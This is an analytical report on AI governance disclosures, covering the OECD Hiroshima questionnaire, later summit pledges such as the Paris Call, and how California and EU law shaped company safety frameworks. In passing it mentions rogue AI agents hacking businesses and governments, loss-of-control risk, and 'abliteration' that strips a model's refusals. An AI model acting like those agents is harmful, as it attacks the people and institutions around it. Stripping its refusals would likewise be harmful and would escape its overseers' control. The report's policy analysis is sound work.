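The G7 governments agreed on the final questions in December 2024, according to *Hiroshima AI Process and Reporting Framework*, a set of slides by two Japanese officials (Teramura and Iida, 2025). The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* has 39 questions in seven sections. Many have several parts, so a company that answered every part would answer about 60 questions. The OECD set no length limit. In its instructions, on the page *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, it estimated that the form would take three to four hours, or three to four minutes for each of the 60 questions.

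| Kind of question | Number | Example | Shortest complete answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open ("how", "what", "when", "describe") | 21 | "How does your organization protect intellectual property, including copyright-protected content?" | A description of one measure |
| "Does your organization" or similar, with space for text | 17 | "Does your organization disclose privacy policies addressing the use of personal data" | "Yes", sometimes with an explanation |
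| Yes-or-no box | 1 | "Does your organization use incident reports" | "Yes" |

Eleven of the 17 "does your organization" questions also ask for detail, with phrases such as "If so, how?" or "Please provide examples". The other six, including the one on privacy policies, don't.

The OECD asked companies only about their current practices, so the form calls for disclosures rather than commitments. Even so, Bogen and colleagues found that most reports didn't clearly separate existing practices from plans and pilots, so readers checking a statement must first work out whether it describes something the company already does.

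Companies attest that their answers are accurate. The OECD checks that they have answered every question, that their links work and that they are based in an eligible country, but it "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". It can remove a company from its list for giving false information or acting inconsistently with what the company reported, though someone outside the OECD would probably have to discover the problem. The OECD also tells companies to leave out confidential information, which is sensible for a public document but gives them an official reason to write little about security.

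### Subjects with no question

The OECD came close to asking about thresholds in two questions. The first was how a company defines and classifies risks, "such as unreasonable risks", which a company could answer with a threshold or just as easily with a list of risk types. The second was how a company tests a model's "fitness for moving beyond the development stage", which a company could answer by describing its red teaming, without saying what result would keep a model in development.

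The OECD also asked how test results affect what a company does about risks, which would have been a natural place for companies to write about delaying or cancelling a release. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications summarises the first round of answers question by question in its guide for new participants, *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026). The summary for this question mentions new guardrails, improved models and revised procedures, but no delays or cancellations. The guide does mention release decisions under another question, on managing risk throughout a system's life.

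The form also leaves out dangerous abilities that the G7 had named. Under the G7's code, companies should test whether a model could help with cyberattacks, but the form's cybersecurity questions are about protecting the company's own systems.

The security questions are much more detailed than the ones on testing. The OECD asked how companies limit access to unreleased model weights, how often they review their security and whether they have a programme for detecting insider threats. The White House commitments of 2023 had already covered access to weights and insider threats. The form is therefore most thorough on a subject governments had asked about from the start, but it omits the main idea of the Seoul commitments, which were made nine months before its launch.

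### What companies sent in

Bogen and colleagues work mostly at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group. They read the 24 reports that organisations had submitted by late November 2025, and interviewed designers of the framework, civil society groups, developers and deployers (organisations that put AI systems to use). Their survey received 110 responses, but they recruited participants through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack, so it shows little about the AI community as a whole. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all submitted reports, donate to Brookings, though the researchers state that donations did not influence their findings.

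The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages, and the organisations interpreted the task differently. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with material on particular models, and one focused on its models. Eight wrote mainly as developers of AI and six mainly as deployers. TELUS Digital, a Canadian company that doesn't deploy advanced AI systems, marked several sections as not applicable. A South Korean preparatory school also took part, and comparing its answers with Google's would tell us little about either.

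About a third of the Hiroshima reports relied on cross-references to their own earlier answers, like Meta's "See response above" in the UK exercise, and a third made heavy use of links to other documents. A company that must answer every question can't leave one blank, so it refers readers to another answer or document.

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) begins its answer on how the company defines risks with "Please see". Anthropic answered the yes-or-no question with only "Yes", and for its risk metrics it referred readers to sections of its website. The report is ten pages long, including the OECD's questions. The report from ABEJA, a medium-sized Japanese company, is also ten pages, and Amazon's is 23, according to the appendix by Bogen and colleagues.

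Bogen and colleagues noticed a similar pattern more widely, in which companies under intense public scrutiny, with the staff to answer in detail, sometimes gave less detail than others and linked to documents they had already published. Smaller organisations with fewer documents to link to tended to answer on the form itself. Linking isn't necessarily evasive, and Anthropic's website may well contain more than ten pages could. But a company can change a linked page at any time, and readers then can't tell from the report what it had disclosed in 2025.

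Some of the companies' cross-references, such as "see above", result from repetition in the OECD's questions and may have been reasonable. The phrase "vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse" appears in three questions, with only a comma's difference. The questions cover, in turn, how a company identifies these problems, deals with them and tells others about them. The Japanese ministry's guide explains to new participants how some of the questions differ.

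### Did the wording make the answers vague?

Bogen and colleagues' central finding is that the vagueness in the answers came partly from the companies and partly from the questions. Many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?", which companies could answer fully without describing how they do X. The journalist Frank Hersey, in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (2025), attributed the differences between reports partly to the form's lack of structure.

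Privacy is Bogen and colleagues' main example. Companies wrote that they had privacy policies but gave little detail about how they obscure personal information in training data or prevent a model from disclosing what it learned from users' prompts.

This example is weaker than it looks because the form covers privacy twice. One question is whether a company discloses its privacy policies, but another is "How does your organization protect privacy?", followed by how it stops its systems from revealing confidential data. If the wording were the main cause, companies should have given the missing detail there. Some gave a little. The Japanese ministry found that many described technical protections or contract terms, such as encryption, keeping no record of users' inputs, and promising not to train models on customers' personal data. So on privacy, the companies seem more to blame than Bogen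 and colleagues suggest.

The shortage of numbers is better evidence that wording matters. Bogen and colleagues found that companies described red teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results. The OECD had asked whether companies use "quantitative and/or qualitative risk evaluation metrics" and "with what caveats", and which test results they publish elsewhere, but it never asked for the results themselves.

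Only two parts of the form clearly call for a figure, the ones that ask how often a company updates its public reports and how often it reviews its security. Even there, a company can avoid giving one. The ministry's guide suggests answering the security question by saying that reviews take place regularly and after a vulnerability is discovered, which gives no specific interval.

Companies are unlikely to give a number unless asked for it, and even a direct question may not be enough. When the UK government asked for response times, most companies gave none.

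A narrow "how" question seems to work better. The OECD asked how companies protect intellectual property, including copyright. The ministry's guide, which draws on the first reports, lists quite precise measures that a company might describe:

- respecting website owners' instructions not to use their pages for training
- removing duplicates from training data, so that a model is less likely to memorise a text
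- checking a model's output for similarity to existing works
- preventing a model from supplying extracts from song lyrics and books that are available online

An outsider could test the last of these in a few minutes. But the guide gives no count of the companies that described each measure, and companies probably had these answers ready, as they did when the UK asked about training data.

Closed questions also make it harder for companies to avoid saying what they don't do, which they seldom mention when describing their practices in their own words. The OECD asked whether companies use independent outside experts to assess risks, and the ministry found some that don't. The question with a yes-or-no box was less useful, because many organisations answered yes and the guide offers no advice on what else to write.

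Bogen and colleagues propose follow-up questions that would be harder to answer vaguely, such as who has the authority to decide in a high-risk situation, how independent the safety team is from the product teams, and whether the board oversees any of this. The OECD's question about how companies build risk management into their governance covers the same ground but lets a company choose what to describe.

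### Volunteered and prompted content

In September 2025, the OECD published *How are AI developers managing risks?*, its own analysis of the first 20 reports. It summarised the findings in *G7 AI transparency reporting*. The table compares some of these findings with the questions on the form.

| Subject | On the form? | What the OECD found |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | No | Developers of highly capable models have thresholds that trigger extra safeguards |
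| The EU's AI Act | No | Companies' ways of classifying risks align with it |
| Security of artificial general intelligence | No | A small number of organisations are exploring it |
| Systemic risks, which affect society as a whole | One question | Larger technology firms tend to concentrate on them |
| Watermarks and similar tools | Two questions | Larger firms are testing them, but few organisations use them |
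| UN Sustainable Development Goals | Two questions | Organisations connect projects on health, education and climate to them |

Capability thresholds are the most important entry because they reached a government report even though the questionnaire had no question about them. Four of the 20 organisations (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) had published frontier safety frameworks by then, and they are probably the developers the OECD meant. They evidently wrote about thresholds because they already had them.

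Even so, the content was not independent of all templates. The first Hiroshima reports were due two months after the Seoul deadline for publishing a framework. Microsoft wrote its framework only after the Seoul summit, and it lists that framework among the documents it used for its Hiroshima report. The report therefore included material that the Seoul governments had requested and the Hiroshima governments had not.

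The question on classifying risks may also have prompted some of it. The Japanese ministry found that many organisations answered with thresholds, often based on their own scorecards or on laws. Most of these seem to be boundaries between low, medium and high risk rather than capability thresholds, but a company that already had capability thresholds would naturally have mentioned them there.

The development goals show the opposite effect. The OECD asked whether companies prioritise AI projects "in support of the UN Sustainable Development Goals", and how they work with community groups on the same goals. Companies had to answer both questions, so many were likely to mention the goals. The OECD presents these mentions as showing that reporting "brought attention to collective interests", but they partly reflect what its form asked.

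The UK government's request had no heading for AI that helps with society's problems, and only Google DeepMind added a section on it. The OECD questionnaire had a section on the subject, and many organisations reported projects. The two groups of organisations differ a lot, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a heading can strongly affect which subjects companies cover. The questions probably had much less effect on the projects themselves, since few companies would start a health project to fill in a form. They mostly affected whether companies mentioned a project and what they called it.

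The OECD asked four questions about benefits and public education, and none about when a company would stop development. The questions about benefits and education were also easy for companies to like, because describing work on education or climate brings good publicity. If a company described its conditions for stopping development, it would create a standard that people could hold it to.

### Why companies took part, and whom they wrote for

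In April and May 2025, three researchers based in Japan interviewed people from 11 of the first 19 organisations to report. Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025), in *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, found that participants were writing for five different audiences:

- international bodies such as the G7 and OECD, to show that they follow emerging norms
- governments and regulators, to gain trust and influence future rules
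- business customers and partners, who want to know about testing and responsibility for risks
- the general public, including shareholders and job applicants
- their own staff

Companies writing for business customers tended to be more technical, while those writing for the public explained ideas with familiar examples. This difference in audience could account for some of the variation that Bogen and colleagues attribute to flexible questions, since two companies can interpret a question the same way and still answer it differently for different readers.

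Seven of the 11 companies were Japanese, and the other four were Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. Anthropic was among the eight organisations that the researchers couldn't interview. Most interviewees had drafted their company's answers. They spoke anonymously and for themselves, which gave them some freedom to complain. Many complained that "the intent of some questions was unclear and difficult to interpret", and said they were unsure how much detail to give.

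Many interviewees said the process had helped internally, because it made legal, technical and policy staff agree on what the company does. SoftBank credits it with better ethics training and refined rules for using generative AI. If so, the questionnaire may have changed some companies' behaviour more than their published answers. The SoftBank example comes from the *Transparency Report for AI Governance Handbook (Version 1.0)* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025), which encourages companies to take part, so its examples are likely to be favourable.

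Other companies' answers contained little that was new, and some interviewees had mostly reorganised information that was already public. KDDI, a Japanese telecoms company, used a generative AI model to produce first drafts from public sources "within seconds", which staff then checked. The questionnaire still made KDDI's practices easier to find, but a draft written this way can't include anything the company hasn't already published.

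#### The objection to ranking

At a meeting in Tokyo on 3 June 2025, Ema and colleagues showed participants criteria for judging the reports and a sample ranking. Some participants objected strongly. The OECD reports that they thought ranking could penalise honesty and discourage companies from taking part. A company that admits it lacks a process would score below one that describes a weak process in impressive language.

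Ema and colleagues largely accepted this. They cite Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it, and they want readers to treat reports as voluntary contributions to openness.

The objection has merit, especially as nobody checks the reports. But the people objecting would have been ranked themselves, and the OECD says the framework exists to help "transparency and comparability". Bogen and colleagues note that companies may resist comparisons that would expose gaps in their practices, and that careful companies get little credit if outsiders can't see that they are doing better than others. Without comparison, a company loses nothing by giving a vague answer.

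#### Model answers

New participants now have examples to follow. The handbook by Ema and colleagues includes a worksheet with a common answer and a more detailed one for each question, both based on reports from April 2025. The Japanese ministry's guide does something similar.

Some of the handbook's advice should make answers easier to check. It tells companies to separate what they have implemented from what they are still working on, to write "Not yet implemented" instead of leaving a gap, and to summarise any linked document in the answer itself. But sample answers make similarities between later reports harder to interpret. If twenty companies describe the same measure in similar words, they may all be doing it or may all have used the same worksheet.

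### Version 2.0

The OECD launched a new version of the questionnaire in Paris on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. It wanted more small and medium-sized companies to take part, and OECD (2026) describes the new form as simpler and more structured. Japan's ministry says the seven sections are unchanged but some of their questions differ.

| | First version | Version 2.0 |
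|---|---|---|
| Company's role | No field, so companies chose a perspective themselves | Companies must state whether they develop models, develop applications or deploy AI; they can choose more than one |
| Questions | The same 39 for everyone | Companies concentrate on those relevant to their role |
| Form of answer | Free text and one yes-or-no box | A mixture of options to select and free text |
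| Tools and metrics | A question on whether companies use risk metrics | A field for naming the tools and metrics in use, linked to an OECD catalogue |
| New technology | "Advanced AI systems" in general | Updated for AI agents and other emerging capabilities |

Participants had asked for most of this. In the Tokyo handbook, six months before the launch, Microsoft suggested separate modules for model developers, application developers and application deployers, and the OECD adopted almost exactly those three roles. Microsoft wasn't alone, since Bogen and colleagues had also recommended different guidance for different roles and a mix of structured and open questions. Still, companies that answer a template can help shape the next one.

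The division into roles should remove many of the "not applicable" answers. It should also let readers compare model developers, which was difficult when some wrote about their models and others about company policy.

The effect on specificity is harder to predict. Many questions in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* include the instruction "Please select all that apply". A list of options reminds companies of practices they might have forgotten to mention, and an unticked box is easier to notice than a missing sentence. But ticking a box takes less effort than writing a vague paragraph, and a company could tick every option without explaining any of them. The field for tools and metrics looks more promising because outsiders can look up a named tool, though the field doesn't require a company to report what the tool found.

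The OECD's announcement doesn't mention thresholds, pausing or loss of control among the changes. It focuses on smaller companies and organisations that use other people's models, for which those subjects matter less. An OECD press release describes the revisions as extending the framework "beyond large model developers". A form that suits a small company using someone else's chatbot may not be the best way to ask a frontier developer when it would pause.

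Fifteen of the 25 organisations from the first round, including Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, are on the OECD's list of those that pledged to use the new form, but Anthropic and Google are not. Mistral AI, which helped design the first version but did not submit a report, has pledged to submit one this time. Meta also helped with the design, but it did not report in the first round and is not on the list.

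The OECD's next review will draw on reports submitted by 1 September 2026 and may show whether the new answers are more specific. The best test would compare the same company's answers on both forms, but the Tokyo handbook warned in November 2025 that readers could no longer see a company's old report once the company updated it. Unless the OECD has changed this, the comparison will depend on copies that others have saved.

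## What did companies promise when later summits asked for something else?

Companies' joint pledges mostly followed the interests of whoever requested them. Chinese companies promised their industry alliance better data security, companies at the New Delhi summit promised India's government evidence about jobs, and signers of the Paris Call promised France's president that they could shut their models down. None of these pledges has thresholds as demanding as those companies had accepted at Seoul. Companies' individual publications were less tied to the host's interests, since most of the Seoul frameworks came out around a summit whose host wanted to discuss something else.

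### China, December 2024

Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The alliance led the work on the six commitments, and CAICT, a state research institute, announced them. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that both organizations operate under China's industry ministry. Companies may have influenced the text, since the alliance is an industry body, but Singer doesn't attribute any clause to them.

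Singer thinks the similarities, including some identical language, are good reason to believe that the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese text. The Seoul organisers had approached Chinese companies before that summit, though only Zhipu signed at the time. In both texts, companies promise to red-team their models, disclose what the models can and can't do, and make someone responsible for safety. Chinese signers also promise to help with "the most pressing challenges faced by society", which is close to the eighth White House commitment of 2023.

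The differences are mostly about security and severe risks:

- Chinese signers promise to detect data poisoning, in which someone tampers with training data, and to encrypt the data their systems handle.
- They promise regular attempts to break into their own infrastructure, and a plan for responding to incidents there.
- They promise "appropriate safety measures" for open-source projects, which matter more to companies such as DeepSeek that release their models openly.
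- Their tests of large models concentrate on reasoning and on reliability in fields such as healthcare, finance and law. The text doesn't mention weapons or cyberattacks by a model's users.
- They promise to define "realistic safety risk baselines", but not to stop if a model crosses one.

Singer suggests that the Chinese government had little reason to want red lines because it was relying on AI for economic growth and didn't want to look restrictive after its earlier crackdown on technology companies. It did want more oversight of some kind. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reports that in July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI" and grouped AI safety with cybersecurity and natural disasters. A text with strong commitments on infrastructure and weak ones on stopping development fits both aims.

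Chinese companies could also reasonably expect the 2024 text to shape later law, which gave them a reason to sign that Western companies mostly lacked. Singer notes that the alliance's recommendations in 2019 and 2020 became the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed both sets of commitments. MiniMax and 01.AI accepted "baselines" in December 2024 and the thresholds in the Seoul commitments two months later, but neither published a framework afterward. We can infer which texts the companies were offered from their signatures, but very little about what they planned to do.

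### Paris, February 2025

The French government renamed its meeting the AI Action Summit. According to CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*, the government used "action" to mean adoption, and President Macron's message was one of optimism and opportunity. The main text, a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, had 62 signatories. Reporters Without Borders, in *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action*, welcomed its reference to the integrity of information but complained that it had no concrete measures.

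The Paris summit didn't follow Seoul's with a new frontier safety pledge for companies, so there is no company text to compare on thresholds, outside testing, incident reporting or deadlines. UKTN's *Paris AI summit declaration ‘not strong enough’ says Lovelace Institute* (2025) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, criticised the agenda for lacking the safety commitments of earlier summits. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, told the Taipei Times (2025) that governments should have turned the existing voluntary commitments into requirements. He wanted companies to test new systems before release and share the results. He also wanted clearer capability thresholds that would trigger audits, and a deadline for binding international law.

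In the weeks around the Paris summit, several companies still published the frameworks they had promised at Seoul. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* describes presentations on company frameworks "hastily organised" in hotels around the city, outside the official programme, which had almost no discussion of risk.

This is the clearest evidence against the idea that a host's priorities decide what companies publish. The companies were meeting a deadline set by the previous hosts. But most of them must have been drafting for months, so the French agenda could hardly have changed those documents and could only have affected what came next. No host set a second deadline, so the signers that had missed the first had no new one to meet.

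### New Delhi, February 2026

At the AI Impact Summit on 18–19 February 2026, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which his government had asked companies to make. Leading frontier developers signed them alongside Indian companies such as Sarvam and Soket, according to Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*.

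Companies made two commitments. The first is to share what they learn about how people use AI. Vaishnaw said these "anonymised and aggregated insights" would inform policy on jobs and skills, the Daily Excelsior reported. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* gives this commitment's title as "Advancing Understanding of Real-World AI Usage". The second is about evaluating models in more languages and local settings.

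Neither of these commitments covers thresholds for dangerous abilities or incident reporting, so Fortune (2026) was generous to call them "a pair of safety commitments". The second concerns testing, but a model can pass an evaluation in Hindi without anyone checking whether it helps with cyberattacks.

The subjects of the promises match what the host wanted. Vaishnaw hoped to build a "Global South-led perspective on AI governance". In the Carnegie India collection *For People, Planet, and Progress*, Singh traces how the summits moved from existential risk at Bletchley to adoption and development in New Delhi. The summit's declaration was similar. More than 90 countries and international organisations endorsed voluntary principles under seven pillars called "Chakras", according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*. The French AI safety organisation CeSIA titled its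 newsletter on the summit *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("seven chakras and zero constraints for AI").

India may have influenced only the choice of subject. Anthropic launched its Economic Index in February 2025, a year before Vaishnaw announced almost the same idea as a commitment. The index analyses millions of anonymised conversations to show how people use Anthropic's Claude models. At least one frontier developer could therefore have kept the first promise without starting anything new.

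### The Paris Call, November 2026

Macron returned to the subject on 9 November 2026 with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, this time asking about risk. He said he had obtained commitments on three priorities, which *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes in French: independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts about serious incidents, and more responsibility for developers.

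The list of signers changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries, ten companies and four civil society groups, including SaferAI, which had graded the companies' frameworks in 2025. By the next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries, with Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK added, and nine companies, no longer including Sakana AI. The wording also differs slightly. The Dutch version and the host's own, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), include "verification" among the urgent subjects, but the Canadian version doesn't.

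| | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Each company sets its own and promises not to exceed them | "Baselines", with no promise to stop | None; signers promise to build a common framework for managing risk |
| Outside testing | Companies explain outsiders' role, "if at all" | Red-teaming experts, who could be employees | Companies support independent evaluation "where appropriate" |
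| Incident reporting | No separate promise | A response plan for infrastructure, with no promise to alert others | Signers "recognize the value" of sharing information on serious incidents |
| Deadline | A published framework by the next summit | None | None |

The Paris Call goes a little further than the Seoul commitments on outside testing, but developers qualified the promise heavily. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets a few outsiders test its models could argue that it has nothing to change. Macron's summary, which called the evaluation "independent and public", was firmer than the sentence the companies signed.

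The wording on incidents gets weaker as it goes on. Signers start by saying they are "committed to" information sharing and early warning systems, but in the details they only recognise the value of better reporting and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They are not required to report any particular kind of incident, to report to anyone, or to meet a deadline.

The most strictly worded promise is to ensure "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. How much this adds depends on the country, because companies already have to follow standards that are law, and the promise requires nothing where no standards exist.

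Developers made one new and fairly concrete promise in Paris, which was to have mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, "including during training and internal use". They didn't say when they would use these mechanisms, although at Seoul companies had promised to set out when they would stop, using their own thresholds. An outsider could ask a company to demonstrate its shutdown mechanism, but couldn't use the Paris Call to argue that the company should have used it.

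Signers also named dangers that the Seoul commitments don't specify, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. They acknowledged the risk of "abliteration" (editing a downloadable model so that it stops refusing harmful requests), but developers promised no particular action to address it.

#### Criticism of the Paris Call

CeSIA said the Paris Call lacked enforcement power, and Stanciuc pointed to the lack of shared risk limits. Scott (2026) wrote in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments, or how well they could work without the American and Chinese governments. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions, but the US didn't sign.

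The sponsors defend the Paris Call as a beginning. They wrote that they wanted to "lay the necessary foundations", and they left the text open to new signers. Macron spoke of security "guaranteed by the commitment of everyone". This doesn't answer the critics' objection that nothing happens to a company that breaks its commitment. It is a better defence of the missing risk limits, which could still come with the common framework, but the signers gave no date for that either.

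Support among companies was narrower than at Seoul. Only five of the twenty Seoul signers (Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI) are on the Dutch list. Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI are not. Mistral signed the Paris Call but, as of the Future of Life Institute's review in mid-2026, had not published the framework it promised in 2024.

### Did companies drop their older pledges?

Companies mostly kept their earlier commitments in name. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute noted after the 2025 summit that the Seoul commitments still applied to all twenty signers, but wondered what would happen to them as hosts turned to other subjects. In 2026 the signers of the Paris Call cited both Seoul and the Hiroshima process as groundwork for their own text.

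Anthropic, for example, keeps a list of its accumulated voluntary commitments, which it updated in July 2026. The list describes the company's practices by subject and names the pledges that each one relates to. The twelve entries on risk, security and public awareness cite the Hiroshima code eleven times and the Seoul commitments five times. They also cite the Seoul AI Business Pledge and the Trusted Tech Alliance. None of them cites the White House commitments, although nobody had formally withdrawn those. Anthropic still does much of what it promised the White House, such as running bug bounties and publishing evaluations, but it now links these practices to other pledges.

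A company can continue to list a pledge after weakening its content. Anthropic removed the promise to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy five days after the New Delhi summit ended, and five months later it still linked the policy to the Seoul commitments. CeSIA's *Le Bon, la Brute et le Truand* observed that most people missed the change because they were watching Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense.

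There is no sign that the summit hosts caused these retreats, though neither Paris in 2025 nor New Delhi had pressed companies about when they would stop. Anthropic gave competition and the lack of regulation as its reasons, and xAI and Google DeepMind had loosened their frameworks in 2025 when no summit was near. The hosts' silence may have made the retreats less embarrassing.

### Had politics changed for everyone?

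A general change in political support for safety rules could explain much of this, even if hosts had no influence. Macron hosted both Paris meetings, so a change of host can't explain why the first avoided the subject of risk and the second focused on it almost entirely.

In early 2025 the pressure was against regulation. At the Paris summit, US Vice President JD Vance warned against foreign rules that "tighten screws" on American technology companies. The University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* connects his speech to the Trump administration's wider agenda, and notes that Meta had announced the end of its third-party fact-checking programme that January. Meta seems to have been adjusting to Washington, regardless of what the French government wanted.

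SecurityWeek reported that at the G7 summit in France in June 2026, Macron urged wealthy democracies to regulate advanced AI together, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for an international forum to draw up guardrails. On 21 September, leaders of more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced systems. France did not sign that appeal, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. The heads of three large AI companies also briefed the UN Security Council that month. *« Pour le bien de l'humanité »*, a report on the briefing, quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying that badly managed AI could endanger humanity as a whole. Scott adds that rogue AI agents had tried to hack businesses and governments, sometimes successfully. These attempts probably help to explain why shutdown and incident alerts became priorities.

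When Macron asked for safety commitments in November, some of the companies had already been asking governments for rules for months, so their signatures on the Paris Call are weak evidence that he changed their minds.

The global political mood explains the New Delhi commitments less well. Nothing in the mood of early 2026 required companies to promise evaluations in more languages, while India's government had obvious reasons to want them. The Chinese emphasis on data and infrastructure also looks more like something the requester chose than a worldwide trend.

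Neither of these explains why the signers included no thresholds in November 2026. The host wanted to talk about risk, several leading companies were calling for regulation, and the signers cited the Seoul commitments in their opening paragraphs. Governments may have preferred to leave thresholds to the common framework, or companies that had spent two years loosening their own thresholds may not have wanted to commit to new ones.

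## Do templates backed by law produce more specific disclosures?

Legal templates have led companies to cover more subjects, but their effect on specificity is mixed. After laws took effect in California and the EU, OpenAI and Google added risks, deadlines and security measures to their disclosures that closely match the legal texts. The companies still say little about how much risk is acceptable, and in places they say less than they once did voluntarily.

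### What the two laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lists ten topics for the framework, including thresholds, outside testing and the security of model weights.

The EU's AI Act imposes special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice are the most capable ones. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), though following it isn't conclusive proof. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, has to show the Commission that it complies some other way.

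Most of the table comes from a comparison by METR (2026). The information on EU fines comes from Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

| | California act | EU duties and code |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those that train a model with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Those that train a model with more than 10^25 operations, with some exceptions |
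| Size of harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident | "Significant impact", with no figure |
| Dangers named | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes by unsupervised AI; loss of control | The same weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
| What companies publish | The framework, and a report with each new model | Summaries of both, only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
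| What they may withhold | Trade secrets, and details that affect cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Anything beyond the summaries |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of global turnover or €15 million |

For a company just above California's revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue. Such a company would probably worry more about a public lawsuit by the attorney general than about the fine.

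California requires companies to explain their redactions, so readers at least know that something is missing. Under the EU code, the AI Office gets an unredacted framework, while the public gets at most a summary. A vague public document may therefore summarize a much more precise one.

Both laws built on what companies were already doing. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that major developers had already made frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that lawmakers had to build on companies' existing approach to get anything passed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* similarly found that the most demanding state bills failed while those that mirrored industry practice became law. SB 53 followed a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, and a California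 State Assembly committee analysis describes it as much narrower than that bill, with a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency. A company whose framework matches the act may therefore have had a similar one before the act passed.

### OpenAI's document for both laws

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is both its California framework and the public summary of its EU one. It uses "systemic" risk to mean any risk that either law covers. Its threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage comes from the California act, but it leaves out the serious injuries that the act also counts. In April 2025, OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework had set the threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Both definitions are specific, but under the legal one OpenAI has to plan for much smaller disasters.

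The EU code's effect is clearest on manipulation. The code requires every signatory to assess harmful manipulation as a risk, and OpenAI's new document has a section on it. This is close to the best evidence there could be of a template's influence, because OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework in April 2025 and then covered it again for the EU. But the section has little detail. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory", sets no tiers, and says monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

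OpenAI describes three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, with examples. A model in the second cyber tier could automate an entire attack on a "reasonably hardened" target. The EU code asks for risk tiers, while California asks only how a company approaches "defining and assessing thresholds", so the code is more likely to be the reason for this format.

The code also asks companies to describe the safeguards they would need at each tier, and to estimate when they will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier reached so far. Those estimates would be among the easiest to check of any statements AI companies have made. OpenAI's public document has no such estimates and doesn't match safeguards to tiers. If the version for the AI Office includes these details, the law has produced specific disclosures, but only a regulator can check them.

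OpenAI says it won't deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels", but it doesn't say which tier would be unacceptable. Its voluntary 2023 framework did specify this, allowing deployment only at "medium" risk or below.

#### Incident reporting

In 2023, when the UK government asked for response times, OpenAI didn't give its current one. California's act now sets two deadlines, and OpenAI's framework has a section on incidents, as the act requires. The section describes how staff detect, investigate and fix problems. OpenAI also writes that it will report to the authorities "within the required deadlines", which commits it to whatever deadlines the law sets without specifying a time.

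So the law did produce a specific deadline, but legislators set it, not the company. This may not matter much to an outsider, since a deadline in a statute binds the company more firmly than one in its own policy. But the company's document adds almost nothing to the law on this point.

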